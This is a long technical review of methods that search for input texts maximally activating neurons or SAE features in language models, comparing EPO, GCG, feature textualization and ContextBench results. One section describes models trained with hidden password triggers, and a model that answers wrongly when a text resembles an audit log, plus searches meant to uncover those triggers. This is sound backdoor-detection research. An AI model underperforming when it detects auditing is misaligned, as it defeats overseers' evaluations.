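The test doesn't show that the method can maximise a single neuron, because reconstruction is a much easier problem. A layer of the standard BERT model has 768 numbers at every position, and the search can use all of them to identify which words are wrong, whereas a single neuron gives one number for the whole text.

*GPT, But Backwards* (2025) introduces SODA, which reconstructs a language model's input by optimising a blend of tokens to reproduce the model's output. SODA shrinks the blend's weights as it goes and periodically resets the optimiser's state. Like restarts, these resets disrupt the search to help it escape local minima. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, about four times as many as the next-best method.

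If the search has access to the model's internal state at each token, it can recover the text one token at a time. The method in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) did this perfectly in its tests, and on compressed models it had to try less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. HardPrompts recovered nothing in the same comparison. At every step, it replaces its vectors with the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and uses it to adjust the vectors. By contrast, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a search that optimises the blend until it converges, then chooses a real token once and measures how much worse that token matches the target.

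Such a measurement can reveal a bad choice because a perfect match is known to exist. Someone maximising a neuron's activation has no known best result to compare against. The search also cannot choose the words one at a time if, like "New" and "York", they raise the activation only together.

### Dropping the requirement of real words

The Gumbel-softmax pushes the search towards real tokens. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped that requirement in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* to see how high the activation could go. Their method, feature textualization, finds the vector that activates a neuron most and then checks which words lie near it.

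For one-word inputs, they used gradient ascent to adjust 30,522 weights, one for each token in BERT's vocabulary, without any limit on their size or sign. They did this for 924 neurons, 77 in each of BERT's 12 layers. They also ran BERT on every token in the vocabulary to find the best real word for each neuron.

The free vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, and the best real words reached 1.28, about 3% as much. The free vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the embeddings of the best words, so length doesn't explain the gap. The average cosine similarity between a free vector and its closest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, looking up the word closest to the free vector would not have found the word that activated the neuron most.

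Local optima among words play no part in this, because the researchers tried every token. The whole gap comes from requiring a real word.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words do not faithfully describe what single neurons encode, and they object to the Gumbel-softmax because it rules out any optimum that lies between words. Their conclusion seems too strong, because in normal use BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation of 42.5 from a vector that matches no token is weak evidence of what the neuron does. Longer texts might also raise the activation well above 1.28. The researchers acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, from local maxima in an uninterpretable part of the space.

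Free vectors came much closer to words when they had to activate many neurons at once. For each of 100 words, the researchers picked the neurons that the word activated most relative to each neuron's own maximum, then searched for a vector that activated the whole group. The original word was never the closest word to the result with groups of 10 neurons, but it was the closest in 67% of cases with groups of 250. With groups of 450, the free vector activated the neurons only 1.7 times as much as the word did. The test is partly circular, as the researchers recognise, because they chose the neurons by their response to the word. It still agrees with the reconstruction results in suggesting that fewer strange vectors fit when there are many numbers to match than when there is a single neuron to activate.

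### What real tokens cost

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, compares free vectors with real tokens on longer inputs. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Akar averaged the difference between a model's internal states on German and English examples to build one that makes the model answer in German.

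The search then had to achieve the same effect through the input. It looked for 20 tokens to place after an English prompt so that the internal state just before the answer matched the state with the steering vector added. The score was the squared distance between the two states, summed over four layers. One version used GCG to search over real tokens, for 250 steps. The other adjusted 20 free vectors by gradient descent, for 150 steps. Akar counted how many of 30 prompts then got an answer in German:

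| Model | Steering strength | 20 free vectors | 20 real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.67% | 53.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.33% | 86.67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.33% | 80.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.00% | 96.67% |

At the lower strength, using real tokens lowered the success rate by 43 percentage points on Gemma and 13 on Qwen. At the higher strength, the drop on Gemma was only 7 points, or two prompts. Adding the steering vector directly worked on 90% of the prompts in that setting, so the real tokens did almost as well as the vector they were meant to approximate.

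On Qwen at the higher strength, real tokens did 27 points better than free vectors. Many of the free-vector runs produced empty answers, and Akar suspects that the target was strong enough to push the model's internal state to values the model could not turn into text. The search minimised the distance to the target, but the table shows how often the model answered in German, so a closer match can give a worse result. Real tokens may have done better because they could not fully match the extreme target.

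Each gap in the table includes the loss from requiring real tokens and any further loss from GCG failing to find the best ones. The one-word BERT experiment separated these two losses, but we can't do that with 20 tokens. GCG probably did miss better tokens on Gemma at the lower strength, because the success rate rose from 53% to 70% when Akar repeated that run with higher numerical precision. Akar notes that a different random seed could account for a difference of this size, in which case the result of a single GCG run depends heavily on chance.

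Akar also replaced each free vector with the nearest real token. None of the resulting texts produced a German answer, even though GCG had found 20-token texts that worked on most prompts. The free vectors solved the matching problem well but were no help in finding real tokens that solve it.

*ContextBench* (2025) describes the Gumbel-softmax as a partial success on smaller language models. Thompson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They favoured going back to searching over real tokens because of the failure on BERT and the low activations that result from replacing a vector with its nearest token.

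## Sixty searches for the strongest input of one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO, their extension of GCG, sixty times on the same neuron, each time from a different random start. The highest activation each run found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

### The price of fluency

A search that maximises activation alone usually ends in gibberish, because fluent texts are a tiny fraction of all possible texts. EPO therefore maximises

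L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where C(t) is the text's cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model at each of its n tokens:

C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | the tokens before tᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the language model gives to the actual next token. Thompson and colleagues studied Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and also used it to judge fluency. Another model could be the judge if it split text into the same tokens, and they found that larger judges led to texts that people understood more easily.

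Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. At 3.7, the model is about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones. Thompson and colleagues count any cross-entropy below 6 as within the range of real text.

The search will give up as much as λ units of activation to lower the cross-entropy by 1. No single value of λ suits every neuron, so EPO uses eight, from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before, and assigns one to each of the eight places, or slots, in the population. A run produces a list of texts called a Pareto frontier. For any text on this list, the run found no other that was both more fluent and more activating.

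These are five of the eight texts on the frontier for neuron 0 in layer 2:

| Text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | 3.75 | −0.05 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizations. In Chap | 4.37 | 2.54 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 6.31 | 4.71 |
| Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage.[^ | 7.63 | 5.89 |
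| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 11.96 | 6.71 |

Between the last two rows of the table, the activation rises by 0.82 and the cross-entropy by 4.33. That trade is worthwhile if cross-entropy has a weight of 0.1, because the penalty then rises by only 0.43, but not if the weight is 1.

Thompson and colleagues believe that using several strengths of fluency penalty also helps the search avoid local optima. They did not test this separately, and Cardoso and colleagues later found that stronger fluency penalties hindered GCG.

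### One round of the search

EPO starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens, each in a slot with its own weight on fluency in L. In each round, it shortlists token replacements and tests a random sample of them, as GCG does, but its gradient estimates the change in L, so the shortlist accounts for fluency as well as activation. Each text produces 32 variants, and each slot keeps whichever of the 256 variants has the highest L under that slot's weight.

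The same child can win several slots, and the results were much worse when Thompson and colleagues limited each child to one. Allowing multiple wins lets a useful word found in one slot spread to all the others in a single round, but it also fills the population with near-copies. On the frontier for a neuron in layer 17, eight of the 12 texts contain "hit on TV, streaming online". Because of this duplication, which Cardoso and colleagues criticise, a population of eight is not equivalent to eight separate searches.

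EPO, as described in its paper, replaces the current text with the best child even if that child scores lower. Melamed and colleagues' pseudocode for GCG does the same. EPO can therefore leave a local optimum by accident, though the EPO paper doesn't measure how often this helps.

A run tests 76,800 texts in 300 rounds, or about one in every 3 × 10^51 possible texts. A single text has about eight times as many neighbours that differ from it by one token, so a run cannot check all the neighbours of the text where it ends.

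### Restarting from one survivor

Every 30 rounds, EPO picks a random penalty weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text with the highest L at that weight, and deletes the other seven. The search then continues from that text, unchanged, rather than restarting from new random text.

The range of fluency weights strongly favours fluent survivors. If EPO restarted from the full frontier of the layer 2 neuron, the survivor at any weight above about 4.1 would be the text about a meeting, which barely affects the neuron. That would be the result in about 35% of restarts. In about 91% of restarts, the survivor's activation would be 2.6 or less, although the frontier reaches 6.71. The slots that select for high activation would then have to climb again from a much lower point.

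The search keeps its earlier finds. Some published frontiers contain more than eight texts, so they must include texts from earlier rounds. Thompson and colleagues report that ten rounds after a restart, the solutions are typically much better along the whole frontier. But they don't compare runs with and without restarts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from restarting rather than from the extra rounds.

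A related method is iterated local search, which changes a good solution at random and then searches again from there. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle explain in *Iterated Local Search* that if the change is too small, the search falls back to the same local optimum, and if it is too large, the search might as well start from scratch. EPO's restart barely changes the slots that already held text like the survivor, but it makes a very large change to the slot that held "OPLE COURT)", which receives the text about a meeting.

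### What the spread proves

All sixty runs targeted L10.N5 (neuron 5 in layer 10) with the same settings and text length, and only the random seed differed. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, the best activation varied even more, from 0 in the worst run to 8.6 in the best.

The best text found has 12 tokens and an activation of 10.2. The global maximum is therefore at least 10.2, so the run that ended at 2.4 reached at most 24% of it. This holds whatever the shape of the landscape.

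A bad run can also mislead a researcher about what the neuron does. Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about giving examples, such as "for example" or "i.e.", while many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. A researcher whose only EPO run ended at 2.4 would probably not have learnt that the neuron responds to "example". Thompson and colleagues ran EPO only once on each of six other neurons and reached top activations from 3.41 to 6.78. The neuron that reached only 3.41 may be hard to activate, or the run may have been unlucky.

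The spread does not prove that the weaker runs stopped at true local optima. Thompson and colleagues describe them as stuck in very different local minima, but each run tested too few neighbours to confirm this. Longer runs might have reached higher activations, although in the one run whose progress they plot, much of the later improvement was in the more fluent texts. Some of the spread may also come from the settings, which they did not tune systematically. In their experience, shortlisting 32 tokens instead of 512 makes the search converge faster but gives much less fluent text, and they suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it during the run.

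Nobody knows how far 10.2 is from the global optimum. The two strongest texts that Thompson and colleagues print have activations of 10.16 and 10.13. They share almost nothing except the word "example", so they probably come from different runs. Two runs reaching almost the same activation with different texts is weak evidence that the maximum is near 10. Both runs could change only one token at a time, and this restriction might have stopped both of them short of the global optimum.

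### How many starts are enough

Suppose that a share p of independent runs reaches the best region. The probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *4.7 Local Search*, gives the example of p = 0.1, where 10 runs succeed 65% of the time and 44 runs succeed 99% of the time. At about 200 seconds per EPO run, the formula gives these figures:

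| Share of runs that reach the best region | Chance that 60 runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.9% | 14 | 47 minutes |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 45% | 299 | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | 7 days |

As the second column shows, sixty runs would very likely have found a text well above 10.2 if 5% of runs led to one, but would more likely than not have missed them all if only 1% did. So texts that beat 10.2 by a wide margin are probably hard for EPO to reach, but they may still exist.

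*Random Restarts in Global Optimization* (Hu, Shonkwiler and Spruill, 1994) shows that the probability of missing the global optimum falls exponentially with the number of restarts, at a rate that depends on how many starting points lead to it. The paper also proves that choosing each start uniformly at random is the best strategy in the worst case, provided that any point could be the optimum. This supports random starts when nothing is known about the neuron, but not necessarily when a passage that activates it is already available.

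Their analysis assumes that a given starting point always leads to the same result. EPO and GCG draw their candidates at random, and Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG runs from the same text could end at quite different activations. The formula still holds if the runs are independent and p is the success rate averaged over both the starting texts and the random draws. An EPO run with nine restarts does not count as ten independent runs, because each restart begins from a text that the previous 30 rounds produced. The textbook makes the same point about partial restarts in general.

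Even if all sixty runs had agreed, they could have missed another answer. *Inference From Random Restarts* (Nehzati and Cussen, 2026) describes a case from economics in which researchers solved a model from several starting points, got the same answer each time, and concluded that multiple solutions did not seem to be a problem. Later researchers found up to nine solutions in a closely related model. The paper shows that repeated agreement quickly becomes strong evidence that most starting points lead to one answer. It is much harder to rule out other answers that almost no starting points lead to.

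Independent restarts can also stop being useful as a problem grows. Lourenço and colleagues report that on larger problems, the results of separate searches cluster more tightly around an average that falls short of the optimum, so another random start hardly ever finds anything better. The fourfold spread on L10.N5 suggests that 12-token searches are far from this point and that restarts are well worth running, though they may help less on longer texts.

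### The phrases that activate the "example" neuron

These are the endings of some of the texts that EPO found for L10.N5:

| End of the text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| omissions, example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
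| %). example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |
| (* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron responds to the Spanish word for "example" and to several misspellings, including "exmaple", which a researcher would have to scan a great deal of text to find. Thompson and colleagues report that "i.e. for example" activates it more strongly than either phrase alone, and that searching a corpus does not find such combinations. They infer that the neuron detects several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present.

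This is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate the effect. The two strongest texts end in ordinary phrases rather than stacked ones. Two of the texts end in "so for example", with activations of 7.34 and 10.13, so the difference of 2.8 must come from the words and punctuation before that phrase. A cleaner test would change only the final phrase, but the paper doesn't report one.

Thompson and colleagues also scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile for passages that activate L10.N5. At a cross-entropy of about 4, where text is about as fluent as real writing, EPO's texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the corpus passages. The sixty runs processed about 55 million tokens, a ninth as many as the scan.

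These texts are still a poor guide to what the neuron does at activations below 5, where it responds to many other things. The paper doesn't report how often ordinary text activates it above 5. If that is rare, the "example" phrases represent only a small part of its normal activity.

Weak activations may matter less than their number suggests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. Keeping about 7.8% of the neurons in the tested parts of the model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, according to the summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). For the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. These tests compare neurons with one another at a single token, where an activation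 of 4 could be among the strongest even if that neuron can reach 10. They therefore don't show that such an activation is unimportant.

### A neuron with no single subject

Even at its highest activations, L3.N1000 (neuron 1000 in layer 3) responds to a mix of text: words for parts of things ("nodal", "modules", "subsystem"), numbered list items such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". The strongest corpus passage had an activation of 4.6. EPO found texts with higher activations, but Thompson and colleagues say the search gave them only a small amount of evidence about what the neuron does.

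For a neuron like this, it helps that separate runs get stuck at different local optima. An optimiser that always reached the global optimum would return the same text every time, perhaps one about subsystems, and the researcher might never see the list items. Thompson and colleagues note that EPO's tendency to get stuck naturally gives its results some variety, and they would like a version that deliberately searches for texts activating a neuron by different routes through the model.

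A list of triggers may also describe such a neuron better than any one text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If L3.N1000 behaves the same way, its different triggers probably belong to separate uses, and a text that combines them would be unusual.

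### When fluency removes the advantage

Thompson and colleagues also compared the search with a corpus on 350 random directions in Pythia's internal state, 50 at each of seven layers. A direction here is a list of 5,120 random numbers, and a text scores highly if the model's internal state lines up with it. They tried three ways of finding a high-scoring text:

- testing 1,024 texts made of random tokens
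- scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile
- running EPO

Some directions are easier to match than others, so the researchers measured each result in standard deviations above the average random text for that direction. EPO produced the highest scores and random texts the lowest. The researchers estimate that random sampling would take around a trillion draws to reach 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, but a normal distribution would require about 30 trillion.

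EPO's advantage disappeared when Thompson and colleagues counted only its texts with a cross-entropy below 6. The corpus passages then scored slightly higher, though the scores were broadly similar. EPO's texts were about as fluent as text from the Pile only when the researchers accepted scores three standard deviations below the best that EPO had found.

This seems to conflict with the result for L10.N5, where EPO's fluent texts beat the corpus. One possible reason is that the L10.N5 comparison used the best texts from sixty runs, while the paper doesn't mention repeated runs for the random directions. A single run can end far below the best, as the sixty runs showed, so more starts might have restored some of the advantage. Random directions may also behave differently from neurons.

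The scan also processed fewer tokens than EPO would have for all 350 directions, 100 million compared with about 320 million. EPO needs a separate run for each direction, and each run processes about 0.9 million tokens.

### Words that the vocabulary splits in two

According to Thompson and colleagues, EPO often gets trapped by two-token words, because a half-finished word makes the text much less fluent. *ContextBench* also attributes EPO's local optima to its one-token changes.

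We can calculate the size of this obstacle from the objective. Suppose "giraffe" is again split into "gir" and "affe", and putting "gir" into a 12-token text adds 6 to the model's surprise at that token and 6 to its surprise at the next. The average over 12 tokens rises by 1, which lowers the objective by exactly λ. The half-finished word is therefore penalised by the equivalent of 10 units of activation in the slot where λ is 10, nearly the full range of L10.N5, but by only 0.1 in the slot where λ is 0.1.

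The population can help the search get past this obstacle. The slot with the lowest penalty can accept "gir" in one round and produce a child with "affe" in the next, and the completed word can then win the slots with higher penalties as well. But the text with "gir" must first be the best of 256 children in the lowest-penalty slot, which is unlikely if "gir" doesn't raise the neuron's activation. EPO must then happen to draw "affe" for the right position before another change overwrites "gir". Some of the misspellings on L10.N5, such as "exampl,", may be words that the search never finished.

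## Larger edits proposed by language models

A search that could insert "gir" and "affe" in one step would avoid the half-finished word. Choosing which tokens to change together is hard because there are far too many combinations to try. A language model can suggest combinations because it has learnt which tokens usually occur together. Researchers have added such suggestions to EPO in several ways, with modest gains.

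### Changing several tokens at random

Shabalin and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to SAE features of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. They began by running Thompson and colleagues' code on an arbitrarily chosen GPT-2 feature that seemed to respond to text about legalisation. The first run found mostly readable text that activated the feature more than any passage in a sample of about 3 million tokens.

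For Gemma, they wrote their own version of EPO, which changes more of the text at a time. It makes each variant of a 20-token text in three steps:

- It picks a random position and draws a new token from the model's own predictions of what should follow the preceding tokens. In 80% of cases, the new token must also be on the gradient's shortlist.
- It redraws each of the other tokens with a probability of 1.5/20, or 7.5%.
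- In 10% of cases, it also swaps tokens between two positions.

For these draws, the search picks a random temperature between 0 and 2, so it tries both likely and unusual replacements. At 0 it always takes the model's most probable token, at 1 it samples according to the model's probabilities, and at 2 it flattens those probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often.

The search redraws about 2.4 tokens per variant on average, and at least two in about 77% of variants. But it computes the model's predictions from the current text, before changing any tokens, so replacing "red" with "New" in "red car" doesn't make "York" any more likely as the second word of the same variant. The search would produce "New York" in a single round only by luck. "York" becomes a likely proposal only in the next round, and only if the search has kept "New car".

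Each run tested 768,000 texts, ten times as many as Thompson and colleagues' runs. Shabalin and colleagues did not compare their version with plain EPO, so we can't tell whether the larger changes helped or how much of their success came from testing more texts.

At the very start of a text, Gemma gives high probabilities to a few odd fragments, such as "increa" and "maneu", and these dominated the first position in the results. The fluency penalty favoured them even when the search did not use Gemma's predictions to choose replacements. Putting the usual opening of a chat message before the text avoided this problem.

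### A corrected reading and a false lead

Most of the texts matched what the researchers expected from the top dataset examples. However, they had thought one Gemma feature responded to something being prohibited, but EPO's texts for it were mostly about meetings, and they concluded that their first reading seemed to be wrong. Testing the feature on meetings without prohibitions, and on prohibitions without meetings, would be a more direct check.

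In another case, the search produced a misleading text. The feature responds to repeated tokens and was easy to activate, and most of the texts showed the repetition clearly. But one of the strongest contained the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat. Someone who saw only that text might have looked for a connection between the feature and "shenanigans".

The likely cause is the score that the search maximised. An SAE has one direction for reading each feature from the model's internal state and another for writing it back when it rebuilds the state. Shabalin and colleagues scored each text by how well the state lined up with the writing direction, so a text could score highly without strongly activating the feature. They suspect that the search chose "shenan" because the feature's direction makes the model more likely to predict that token next. A better optimiser would not fix this,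 since it would only find more texts of the same kind.

They also tried to activate two features on the same token, one for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman. This worked only when they gave fluency very little weight, and neither feature reached its maximum. Cardoso and colleagues later used the same formula for combining two features and found that some pairs can't be activated together at all.

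### Rewriting and refilling the text

The main test of larger edits is *ContextBench*, which Robert Graham and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026. It includes 205 SAE features from a Gemma model and a Llama model, chosen to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Graham and colleagues argue that a search may need to change several tokens together to reach text that is both fluent and strongly activating, and they extended EPO with two methods for doing so.

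Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives its current texts, ranked by activation, to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o has to look for patterns and write new texts of the same length. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the highest-ranked texts, at least one should stay close to the top one, and others should test different guesses about what activates the feature. EPO then adds these texts to its population and continues to refine them one token at a time.

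Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting measures the feature's activation at each token and freezes the tokens with the highest activation, plus a few random ones to preserve some of the sentence structure. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, then replaces the rest of the text. Like BERT, LLaDA learnt to restore missing tokens using the words on both sides, but it can refill most of a text at once, whereas Foote used BERT to swap a single word.

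Refilling can't correct the tokens it freezes. If the invented neuron fires at "car" in "red car", LLaDA can change "red" but not "car", so it can't reach "New York". The activation at a token also depends on the tokens before it, which may have low activations. LLaDA might therefore replace the words that caused the frozen token's high activation. GPT-4o can change anything, but to find "New York" it would have to guess the name of a city from a list of texts about cars.

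The researchers ran each search three times per feature, using 36-token texts and starting from random pieces of web text. Each run lasted 150 rounds, so GPT-4o rewrote the candidates at most three times per run and LLaDA refilled them at most ten times. By the researchers' timings, runs took about 13% longer with GPT-4o and 3.5% longer with LLaDA, so extra computing time is unlikely to explain much of any improvement.

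### How often the larger edits won

The researchers compared the best text from each method, counting only texts with a cross-entropy from 3 to 9. Text below 3 is often one word repeated, and text above 9 is clearly not fluent. The upper limit is generous. Thompson and colleagues considered only texts below 6 to be in the range of real text, though they measured cross-entropy with a different model.

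The results below cover the 102 Gemma features. The last column, from the 2025 version of the paper, gives each method's median activation, scaled so that the median for top dataset examples is 1.

| Method | Beats plain EPO | Loses to plain EPO | Beats top dataset example | Median activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EPO | – | – | 95% | 2.40 |
| EPO with GPT-4o rewriting | 57% | 38% | 94% | 2.81 |
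| EPO with LLaDA refilling | 60% | 37% | 96% | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3% | 97% | 13% | 0.77 |

Both kinds of larger edit did slightly better than plain EPO. Rewriting beat it on 58 features and lost on 39, and refilling beat it on 61 and lost on 38. If the methods were equally good, splits at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time for rewriting and 3% for refilling. The median activation rose by 17% with rewriting and 13% with refilling, which is small next to the fourfold spread between runs of plain EPO on a single neuron. Running EPO from more starting points might have done as much, with more compute.

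The last row is the clearest evidence that the search itself matters. GPT-4o was given a written description of the feature and its top dataset examples, and had to write activating text without using gradients. Its text usually activated the feature less than those examples did. GPT-4o was useful only in combination with EPO, which could supply the texts that had worked so far and improve on what GPT-4o wrote.

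Larger edits seem to help most with features that respond to many different words. The researchers found that activations rose with the variety of a feature's vocabulary, most steeply for the two extended methods. This makes sense because a language model can suggest new words on the same theme. If a feature fires on one particular word, the model has little left to suggest once the search has found that word.

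### Stronger text or more fluent text

A win under these rules doesn't prove that a larger edit took the search out of a local optimum. EPO may already have found a text with a higher activation that didn't count because its cross-entropy was above 9. Making that text slightly more fluent would then produce a win without any rise in activation.

Another task in *ContextBench* suggests that this happens. The search had to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model would predict a different word later, for example "injured" instead of "triumphant" at the end of a hike. The benchmark measured how much the gap between the model's scores for the two words changed. With GPT-4o's rewriting, 76% of the texts fell within the fluency limits, compared with 40% for plain EPO, but the texts within those limits were no more effective. Their average improvement was 1.65 with rewriting and 1.80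 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a similar effect. The smaller model wrote more fluent sentences, with an average cross-entropy of 5.4 instead of 8.5, but the average improvement fell from 2.18 to 1.71. It still won 60% of comparisons when only texts within the limits counted. A method can therefore win more often under the fluency rule even though it raises the score less.

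Fluency probably doesn't account for the whole gain on SAE features. In the 2025 version, the medians over all the texts each method produced, regardless of fluency, were 1.82 for plain EPO, 1.96 with rewriting and 2.10 with refilling. These medians mix weak texts with strong ones, so they are a poor guide to the best text each method can find, but they suggest that refilling in particular raised activations as well as fluency.

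The advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers maximised a feature's average activation over all the tokens instead of its highest activation at any one of them. Rewriting then beat plain EPO on 48.5% of features and lost on 47.5%, while refilling won on 53.5% and lost on 46.5%. GCG did better than all three, beating plain EPO on 68% of features. This may be because a gain at any position raises the average, so a search can improve it one token at a time and has less need for coordinated changes.

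GCG's highest activation exceeded plain EPO's on only 6% of features, partly because many of GCG's texts were not fluent enough to count. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when ranking the methods and found that GCG did better than plain EPO.

### Two misleading labels

Researchers often rely on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their top dataset examples and short descriptions. Graham and colleagues found that this information was misleading for two features.

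One feature probably responds to fame in general. Its top examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with text about famous people from the past. The examples may have been mostly about recent celebrities because the corpus mentions them more often.

The written description of the other feature was wrong. The EPO methods found that the feature fires mostly on the number "1". GPT-4o, working alone, followed the description and wrote texts that activated the feature less. In EPO-Assist, the same model sees only the texts the search found and their ranking, so a wrong description can't mislead it.

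These examples support using a search alongside a corpus, but they do not specifically support larger edits, because plain EPO beat the top dataset example on 95% of features, almost exactly as often as the two extended versions.

### A password that gives no clues

*ContextBench* also includes a test with a known solution. The researchers trained three copies of a Gemma model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared before the question. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", one, two and three tokens long. The search had to find text that made the model favour a wrong answer over the correct one, without access to the password.

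| Method | One token | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The scoring gave partial credit for part of a password, so the zeros suggest that the searches found none of its words. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is in place. If "flower" alone has no effect on the model whose password is "blooming flower", nothing leads the search to keep it.

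Even the one-token result may be partly luck. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. With the 256 texts per round that Thompson and colleagues used, 50 rounds of random guessing would have about a 5% chance of trying "flower".

This is a plateau, unlike the trap at "red car", where a language model might well propose "New York" because the two words so often go together. The password has no effect until a language model proposes the exact phrase. GPT-4o would receive a ranked list of texts, but if none of them affects the model through the password, the ranking contains no hint about flowers. LLaDA would have no reason to freeze "flower" rather than any other token.

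A language model rules out meaningless combinations but leaves too many sensible ones to try. Suppose there are only a million plausible two-word phrases, and GPT-4o writes ten texts three times, with 35 neighbouring pairs of words in each text. It would try at most 1,050 phrases, or about 0.1% of the total. The researchers ran only plain EPO and GCG on the passwords, so this argument is untested, but it would be surprising if larger edits made much difference.

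The search also found texts that raised the score for other reasons. Some prefixes contained a different question or a new task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet, which distracted the model from the original question. Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength" and made the model answer wrongly for no obvious reason. The researchers describe these as local optima. Once the search finds such a text, it can keep improving it, but the score still provides no information about the password.

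Maximising a different score can help where a larger edit can't. In a related test, the model answered wrongly when the text looked like a log entry showing that someone was auditing the model. EPO found nothing similar when it maximised the wrong answers. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to recognise audit entries. When EPO maximised the probe's output, it found texts such as "Issue ValueError auditing bootstrap deadlock trivi per specification", which are not very fluent but are much closer to the real trigger.

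The probe probably helped because its output can rise when a text looks only slightly more like an audit entry, so the search can improve one token at a time. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and someone looking for an unknown trigger would have none.

Random restarts cannot replace such a signal, because a new starting text almost certainly lies on the same plateau. They are more promising when the search is stuck at an ordinary local optimum, but Graham and colleagues report that EPO often remains stuck there even after restarting from a partly random population.

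## Search methods compared on 486 SAE features

EPO's restarts discard all but one text, so the whole population then descends from that text. Cardoso and colleagues designed their method, ADAPT, to maintain several independent lines of texts. They compared it with GCG, EPO and a plain beam search on 486 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google.

### Choosing the features

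The features come from six of the model's 26 layers, from near the bottom to the very top, with 81 features per layer. The researchers sorted the first 1,000 features of each layer's SAE by three properties:

- Density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which the feature fires.
- Locality is the feature's highest activation in a passage divided by the sum of its activations over the whole passage, averaged over its top dataset examples. A feature that fires on only one token per passage has a locality of 1.
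- Diversity is the number of different tokens on which the feature peaks in its top examples, divided by the number of examples. If it peaks on "bit" in all ten examples, its diversity is 0.1.

They split each property into low, medium and high, and sampled features from all 27 combinations. With 81 features per layer, that is an average of three per combination (the paper gives four, which would make 108 per layer). This sampling gives rare kinds of feature as much weight as common ones, so the averages do not describe a typical feature of the model.

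The study used two measures. The activation ratio is the activation of the text a search found, divided by that of the top dataset example. The activation rank is the text's place among the 15 strongest distinct dataset examples, from 1 if its activation is higher than all of theirs to 16 if it is higher than none. If the top example reaches 40 and the search text reaches 30, the ratio is 0.75, but the rank could be 2 if the other examples are all below 30, or 16 if they are all above it. The ratio has no upper limit, so a few features with very high ratios can pull up its average.

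The top dataset example is a fairly undemanding standard. For the layer 25 SAE, Neuronpedia lists a corpus of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens in all. Thompson and colleagues scanned over 100 times as much text for their "example" neuron. But the searches produced texts of only about ten tokens, so they may not be able to match the top example for features that need a longer passage to fire fully.

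### How ADAPT works

ADAPT starts with single tokens (5,000 in this test) and runs three separate beam searches. At each step, a beam search extends its texts with likely next tokens from the language model, measures the feature's activation on the extended texts, and keeps the 30 best.

Beam search using the model's suggested next tokens can build phrases that single-token swaps can't reach. If "New" is in the beam, the model will probably suggest "York" as the next token, and the search never has to pass through "red York" or "New car". The same goes for "gir" and "affe". But the first half must still score well enough to stay in the beam.

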